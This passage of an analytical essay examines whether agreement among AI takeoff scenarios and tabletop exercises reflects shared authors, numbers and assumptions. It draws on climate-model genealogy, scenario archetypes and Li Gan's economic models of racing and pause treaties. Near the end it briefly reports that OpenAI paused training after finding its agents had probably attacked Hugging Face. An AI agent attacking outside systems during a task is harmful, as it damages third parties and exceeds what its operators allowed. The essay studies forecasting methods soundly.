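If the organisers had recruited AI policy researchers instead, they would probably have chosen chips out of habit too. Suppose habit would lead them to chips 90% of the time. Their choosing chips would then raise confidence that chips are the most practical thing to monitor only from 40% to 44%.

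The exercise with inspectors is more informative partly because its result could lower confidence, and an exercise can raise confidence only if a different result would lower it. If the inspectors decided to monitor electricity, for instance, belief that chips are the most practical choice would fall from 40% to about 9%.

Even if the inspectors chose chips, other explanations would remain. The organisers wrote the account of how companies build AI and may have made chips sound easier to count than they are. The result would also concern only which kind of monitoring is most practical, and governments might still decide not to monitor anything.

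### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists have faced the same problem with far more data. They run many climate models and often cite agreement between them as a reason for confidence. *What Does it Mean when Climate Models Agree?* (Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, 2010) found 118 articles that did this in a rough survey of six leading journals since 1990. It also pointed out that the field had no systematic way to assess whether the models were independent.

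In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by how similar their output was. They used control simulations, which are run without outside influences such as rising greenhouse gas levels, and measured how temperature or rainfall in each model varied from place to place and over time. They then grouped similar models into clusters, and similar clusters into larger ones, to produce something like a family tree. Models from the same institution were very similar, as were successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component.

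Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, studied a new generation of climate models. They found that most were closely tied to their predecessors, and some also shared ideas and code with other models. This supported an earlier suspicion that the new models were not independent of each other or of the previous generation.

Kuma and colleagues (2022) report in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* that the problem became worse in the next generation of models, partly because some models contributed many more runs. Several of these models also predicted much more warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide than assessments that combine several kinds of evidence did, so some averages across the models differed from those assessments.

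The 2013 study also found that the new models matched observations better than the old ones, and that the worst models had disappeared. Climate models can therefore become more alike because they share code or because they are all getting closer to the real climate. Greater accuracy can't explain why models from the same institution are especially similar, since every institution is modelling the same planet, so that similarity was evidence of common ancestry. The evidence of accuracy came from comparing the models with observations.

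In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) examined what we can conclude when climate models of the time agreed about future climate change, and called the findings "disappointing". The arguments she considered don't justify inferring from agreement that a prediction is likely to be true, having much more confidence in it, or treating the evidence for it as more secure.

Her conclusion is about arguments from agreement, and climate predictions can have other support. Dethier, who has also written about climate models, thinks the problem lies in relying on agreement and expects other uses of the models to be more informative. Schupbach also cites the philosopher Lloyd, who views agreement more favourably. Lloyd considered 14 models in which greenhouse gases are a key cause of warming, and thinks their agreement supports the claim that these gases cause warming in the real world.

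Takeoff scenarios lack the outside check that made the climate comparison useful. Readers can compare the early parts of a scenario with events as they happen, but nobody can yet compare its ending with a real takeoff. If two scenarios end similarly, readers have to judge from the texts and their history whether the authors were both right or had the same influences.

### Hundreds of futures and six types

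A review of written futures is closer to the case of AI scenarios. Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues (2012), in *Scenario Archetypes*, were working on a British project about sustainable cities and wanted to know whether they could reuse an existing set of scenarios. The project had found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011. Hunt and colleagues matched more than 160 of them to six types that the Global Scenario Group, an international research team, had developed from 1997 onwards:

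| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Market Forces | Free markets and economic growth dominate |
| Policy Reform | Governments push hard for sustainability, but lifestyles change little |
| New Sustainability Paradigm | People adopt new values in a closely connected world |
| Eco-Communalism | People live in small, largely self-reliant communities |
| Fortress World | Elites protect themselves and leave the majority in poverty |
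| Breakdown | Institutions collapse and conflict spreads |

Hunt and colleagues found it reassuring that scenarios by different authors, using different methods, fitted the same types. But they report many links between the scenarios. A set of African scenarios drew on four of the six types, and members of the Global Scenario Group helped write scenarios for the United Nations Environment Programme. Other authors used the same methods or driving forces, which Hunt and colleagues say made similarities unavoidable.

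The methods could explain much of the agreement. Many of the British scenarios used two axes, for example one from global to regional and one from economic to environmental priorities. Authors who write one scenario for each quadrant get four worlds, whatever they think is likely. The usual advice is also to write no more than four scenarios, because audiences find more hard to follow.

The matching was also loose. Hunt and colleagues started with the six types and looked for scenarios with similar descriptions and values. Some scenarios fitted more than one type. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's A2 scenario, for example, appears under both Fortress World and Breakdown. Hunt and colleagues consider it a great advantage that the types can fit any set of axes. This flexibility makes the types convenient but weakens the evidence, because they would match many scenarios even if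 their authors had little in common.

Scenarios written before 1997 could be better evidence, since their authors can't have copied the types. Hunt and colleagues cite an earlier review by Morita and colleagues, which sorted 124 scenarios from 1980 to 1999 into four groups. Three closely matched the Global Scenario Group's types. But the Global Scenario Group could have borrowed from the older scenarios, and Raskin, who helped develop the six types, also co-wrote Morita's review.

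The fourth group in that review contained 21 optimistic scenarios about advanced technology, including some in which technology solves most of humanity's problems. None of the six types matched this group. Hunt and colleagues suggested that it might not need its own type, because technology already plays a part in the other types. Leaving it out may be reasonable for a project about cities, but doing so removes the group most relevant to AI and makes the agreement look more complete than it was.

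Hunt and colleagues say that scenarios are not forecasts, so the similarities they found can't show which future is likely. The similarities are better evidence of which futures people find easy to imagine. Hunt and colleagues think four of the types may have become so popular because people can picture living in those worlds. That makes the types useful for starting a discussion with city planners, but a future that nobody finds easy to picture could still happen.

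## How to find shared assumptions and test whether they drive the agreement

AI scenarios can resemble one another because their authors had the same advisers, used the same numbers or played the same games. Many of these connections are public, and readers can use them to look for assumptions that two scenarios may have taken from the same source, though a connection doesn't prove that one scenario copied the other.

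### Documented links between the exercises

Many of the links involve the AI Futures Project, which produced both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* and runs its own tabletop exercise. The Centre for Future Generations consulted experts including Kokotajlo, Lifland, a RAND researcher, two people with past or present ties to Convergence Analysis, and Tom Davidson, who later criticised *AI 2040*. The Centre's team also belonged to the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group of researchers who met regularly to criticise one another's scenarios.

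The dates help show what the Centre borrowed. It shared its first draft in September 2024, about seven months before *AI 2027* came out, so its basic storylines can't come from the published scenario. Both could still draw on the same earlier source. The Centre says Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario gave it early ideas about what to track, such as compute availability and competition between organisations.

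Its numbers depend more directly on *AI 2027*. The Centre usually caps each year's largest training run at what *AI 2027* expects the best-equipped American company to manage. Compute in the Centre's scenarios initially grows by 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, which the Centre calls consistent with the 3.4 times in *AI 2027*. If the two exercises agree about the growth of compute, their agreement counts as little more than one opinion.

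RAND has links to several of the other groups. Özcan and Juijn, who worked on the Centre's scenarios, wrote a 2025 RAND report with Afek Shamir, who later wrote about RAND's European exercises. Sarma and colleagues cite that report. They also had language models draft most of their review, which people then checked and revised. Teams that draft with models trained on the same writing about AI could produce texts that agree, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

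Funding is harder to trace. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major donor. In September 2025, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported a grant of $1.44 million from the fund and another $3.05 million from private donors. These donors would link the group to other exercises only if they had paid for those too. The group had also run about 35 tabletop exercises, and a player who later wrote a scenario could have carried the game's assumptions into it. Outsiders can't check this without a list of players.

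Links like these make agreement less impressive, but not worthless. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. Davidson, for example, is inside this network and disagreed publicly. The links matter most when a specific number or rule has passed from one exercise to another, because a reader can then change it and see what happens.

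### Two economics papers with borrowed numbers

Two papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, make this possible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examines why competing AI companies move so fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how long two rival countries could keep a pause going.

Both papers take their main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan calls these inputs illustrative. His papers therefore add no evidence for an 18-month takeoff or a 75% risk, and citing them for either would count the AI Futures Project's example twice. The papers also use the same model of takeoff, so they aren't independent of each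 other.

In the racing paper, three companies divide their compute between customers, safety work and research that makes AI more capable. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. Because safety knowledge builds up over time, delay makes each new level of AI safer when it arrives, although it also means living with dangerous AI for longer. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay.

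A racing company slows down until

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. A rule that bound every company equally would keep slowing them until V = r. There are two reasons for the difference. Each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each hopes to take the prize from the others, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when one company wins it instead of another.

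With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

Gan chose κ so that the companies in the model would put half of their compute into research, the pace that gives an 18-month takeoff. The fast race is therefore an input, so the model doesn't show that companies will race. Gan then uses the model to work out how a common rule would change the race. Under that rule, the companies would put only 0.06% of their compute into capability research, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

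Gan then reran the model with other inputs:

| | 75% risk, 18-month takeoff | 25% risk, 18-month takeoff | 75% risk, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Risk that the rule removes | 69 points | 21 points | 71 points |
| Part removed by ending the contest for the prize first | 63 points | About 15 points | 65 points |

In all three cases, a common rule is much safer than a race. The claim that the contest is the main cause of the danger has weaker support, because the result depends on which cause Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap when the risk is 75%, but only 44% when the risk is 25%. At the lower risk, the companies' disregard for the danger they impose on one another matters more.

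The takeoff can also be too short for the model. If it takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make companies settle on putting half of their compute into research, because rushing avoids so much exposure to dangerous AI that the usual trade-off no longer holds. Companies still race if Gan keeps the original κ, but he can no longer reproduce the pace he started with. *AI 2027* fits most of its takeoff into a single year, so the paper's main results may not apply to it.

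The assumption that matters most is that safety research teaches people something, which isn't one of the borrowed numbers. If it taught them nothing, V would be negative at every speed, and companies wouldn't slow down either when racing or under a common rule, because delay would only prolong the danger. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and the long pause in *AI 2040* also depend on researchers using the extra time well, so agreement among all these works that slowing down helps can't be evidence that safety research works.

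### How long a pause lasts when the inputs change

The treaty paper describes a scenario in which the leading country is six months ahead. If the leader paused alone, its rival would need 12 months to catch up, because the rival makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. Both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project.

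Now suppose both countries pause but keep adding chips. A country that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with. The rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months, but the date moves a lot:

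| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |

The 18.9-month figure depends on how much each country values survival and control, and Gan says no evidence guides those values, so it is not a forecast that Plan A's five-year pause would fail. The more reliable finding is that the time to respond keeps shrinking as long as compute keeps growing. An agreement that also froze compute would stop this, which supports the versions of Plan A that limit compute instead of algorithms.

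The result also depends on the borrowed catastrophe probability. Gan's main example assumes milder risks than the AI Futures Project does. When he uses the group's risks instead, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart its research even if it caught the rival cheating, so the threat to restart wouldn't deter the rival. When he starts from a 25% risk, the threat is credible from the beginning, but a pause is worth so much less that the agreement fails almost immediately.

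### What supports the recurring assumptions

Four assumptions recur in the exercises: AI automates AI research, two countries race, compute is the bottleneck, and a lead can be decisive. The amount of evidence for each varies widely.

The best-supported assumption is that AI will do more and more AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. Sarma and colleagues cite its finding that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

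It is less clear that research speeds up as a result. In an experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools than without them, although they believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools date from early 2025 and are well out of date, but the gap between the programmers' beliefs and their measured speed is still a reason to be careful with companies' own reports. A takeoff also requires faster progress, and Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace.

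The evidence for a race between two countries is mixed. The Centre for Future Generations takes competitive models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba as a sign that the American lead may narrow. The size of that lead is a matter of judgement, and in the worked example Gan uses, it ranges from four to eight months. Sarma and colleagues cite Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology through their economies, which weren't always the ones that pioneered it. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months may matter much less than the scenarios suggest, and countries outside the race could matter more.

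Developers behave as if compute is the bottleneck. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. The Centre cites an estimate that training runs of 10²⁹ operations will be feasible by 2030, over 200 times larger than the largest run it lists for 2024. These figures are good evidence that compute is useful, but weaker evidence that a government that controls chips controls AI, because the Centre also warns that capability and compute don't rise in step.

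There is hardly any direct evidence for a decisive lead. Gan's treaty paper shows how much can depend on what "decisive" means. In his main example, a country that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes research and still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the cheater can use it to attack its rival. Gan assumes that a temporary lead has this value. Many scenarios make a similar assumption that readers can't easily remove.

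### Tests for an inherited assumption

Sarma and colleagues report that influential forecasting models usually come from a single team or person, and that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce them. They recommend that outsiders challenge the main assumptions and compare predictions with outcomes. Written scenarios and games could go through similar tests:

| Test | Closest attempt so far |
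|---|---|
| Remove one assumption and run the exercise again | Gan's reruns; the *AI 2027* variant changed several inputs at once |
| Give the same opening to people who reject it | *AI 2027* invited alternative scenarios, but their writers could change the opening |
| Classify endings without knowing who wrote them | No clear example |
| Write down the expected outcomes beforehand | No clear example |
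| Compare groups with no links to one another | RAND's European exercises, which had one organiser and one main source |

Some exercises would be easy to rerun. The Centre for Future Generations could restore the discarded futures in which the United States and China race even though AI doesn't speed up AI research, and check whether its conclusions about arms races and treaties still hold. If they don't, those conclusions depend on automated research, and readers who doubt that AI will automate research can ignore them.

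An assumption that nobody has written down is harder to remove. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) developed a method that could help. Several language models break an argument into premises, label each one as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value, and fill in premises that the speaker left out. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

Koçak and colleagues applied the method to podcast interviews about AI. Of the 1,943 conclusions they found, 76% relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, but only 9% of their factual ones. Scenarios consist largely of causal claims, so the method could reveal many unstated assumptions in them. The language models might miss an assumption that they learned from the same literature as the scenario writers, so people from outside the field should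 check some of the scenarios by hand.

### A study design

One study could combine all five tests. Suppose scenarios end with governments inspecting each other's data centres, and the study's organisers want to know whether that ending comes from the situation described or from who wrote the scenarios.

The organisers would write one opening in four versions. AI either speeds up AI research or doesn't, and China is either six months or five years behind the United States. Everything else stays the same. They would then recruit 60 teams of three people, 20 from each of these groups:

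- people who have worked on AI scenarios
- people who have publicly argued against a takeoff
- people with no ties to the field, such as arms inspectors, trade negotiators and historians of industry, at least half of them from outside the United States and Europe

Within each group, the organisers would randomly assign five teams to each version. Every team would have to accept its opening for the exercise, write a scenario for the next five years, and name the step in the opening that it found hardest to believe. It would also estimate the probability of ten outcomes, so that the organisers could distinguish a team's favourite story from what it thinks likely.

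Before recruiting anyone, the organisers would publish the ten outcomes, a definition of inspection that excludes vague cooperation, and the result each explanation predicts. An editor would remove names, dates and references to earlier events from the endings, since these often reveal a story's opening. Two coders would then classify the endings without knowing which group had written them.

Suppose that 24 of the 30 teams whose opening includes automated research write an ending with inspections, but only 9 of the other 30 do. The difference is 50 percentage points, give or take about 22, so including automated research would clearly affect the choice of ending. If instead the rate is 80% among people who have worked on scenarios and 30% in the other two groups, whatever the opening, choosing inspections is probably a habit of the field. If all three groups choose inspections at similar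 rates under every version of the opening, neither explanation holds, and it becomes more likely that inspections are the practical choice.

Sixty teams would be enough to detect only large effects. With 20 teams in each group, a gap of less than about 30 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. Because participants would only be imagining what governments would do, the study could show why exercises agree, but not whether governments would really allow inspections.

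### People who argued for months and still disagreed

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another. Participants exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts over several months, according to Convergence Analysis. The specialists began with much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and the two groups hadn't converged by the end.

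Koçak and colleagues mention another project in which small groups of opposing experts worked together for months, also with little convergence. If the two sides had merely known different facts, months of discussion should have brought them closer. Koçak and colleagues' own analysis suggests why it didn't. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk in the interviews and compared every opposing pair from different speakers. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions couldn't both be true. The figure was 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships.

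The speakers rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today and that extinction is unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they all come from 193 conclusions on a single podcast. Still, the pattern fits the tournament results.

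This means that a more accurate account of the present won't resolve much of the disagreement between scenarios. A superforecaster and a worried expert could accept the same opening but disagree about almost every later step. If only one side writes the scenarios, the endings will tend to match even when the writers are careful with the facts. Published scenarios may therefore agree more than well-informed people do.

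The Institute also regularly surveys a panel of experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when AI will outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree this has happened by 2100. If it happens by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

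The two groups are now only three years apart on timing, although similar groups were far apart on extinction in the earlier tournament. People can evidently agree about when very capable AI will arrive but disagree about what it will do. Both groups might also be wrong about the date. The Institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the superforecasters, who expect progress to be almost as slow, are probably underestimating it too.

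### Scenarios and the events of 2026

*AI 2027* is being graded against events, but so far this can test only the opening its two endings share, because the vote that separates them takes place in October 2027. An accurate opening makes both endings more credible by the same proportion, so it can't help a reader choose between them. It can favour *AI 2027* over scenarios with a different opening, but only on points where the openings disagree. Rapid growth in AI companies' revenue, for instance, fits *AI 2027*, but people who expect a long plateau in AI research could have predicted it too.

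Readers can also compare real events with the agreements in scenarios. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is to have internal safety controls, a team that makes sure those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI.

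The accord looks more like the audits that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, except that those could be compulsory. It would be a stretch to count it as a step towards the treaties in *AI 2040* or the 2023 workshop, where someone can force a developer to stop. Gan expects companies to race as fast under the accord as before, because each still gains as much from speed. That follows from the accord's terms and the structure of his model, so it doesn't depend on the borrowed 75%.

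His estimate of how much audits could reduce the risk does depend on it. If audits led every company to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of its compute, the companies in his model would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. If the companies also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to about 4%.

Companies have slowed down without such a rule. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training after finding that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and it paused more work in September. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). These pauses count against any scenario in which competition prevents a leading company from stopping. They aren't evidence of enforcement, because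 the companies chose when to stop and could choose when to resume. Gan's model can't explain the pauses, because each company in it picks one speed for the whole takeoff.

Axios reported that the United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks. Talks after a frightening incident resemble the "Diplomacy" scenario, but they are poor evidence for a good ending because both of that scenario's endings begin with the same cooperation. A commitment to let inspectors into data centres would be much better evidence, because few of the bad endings include such a commitment that people can check.

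### When a scenario influences what it describes

Some events may match a scenario because people read it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The chip industry used it as a schedule, and companies knew they would fall behind if they missed it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of rapid AI progress could similarly attract money and talent, which then produce rapid progress.

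*AI 2027* had the chance to influence people, since its website had received about a million visitors by September 2025. Its documented influence is much smaller. The AI Futures Project reports that two people said its tabletop exercise led them to change careers. Nobody has shown that the scenario caused the pauses, the accord or the talks with China, and the attack on Hugging Face explains OpenAI's August pause well enough without it.

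Publishing a scenario could also make it less likely to come true. If a government reads about an AI takeover and prevents one as a result, the scenario will look wrong even if the takeover would otherwise have happened. A failed prediction about policy is therefore as hard to interpret as a successful one.

Predictions that readers can't easily affect are a better test. An official who has read *AI 2027* can propose a treaty, but can't make a training method produce an honest AI. Before grading a scenario, researchers could separate the predictions its readers could easily affect from the rest. When a real decision matches a prediction, they could ask the people who made it what they had read and when. If a scenario does well only on decisions its readers were able to make, its success may show more about how persuasive it was than about how well its authors understood AI.
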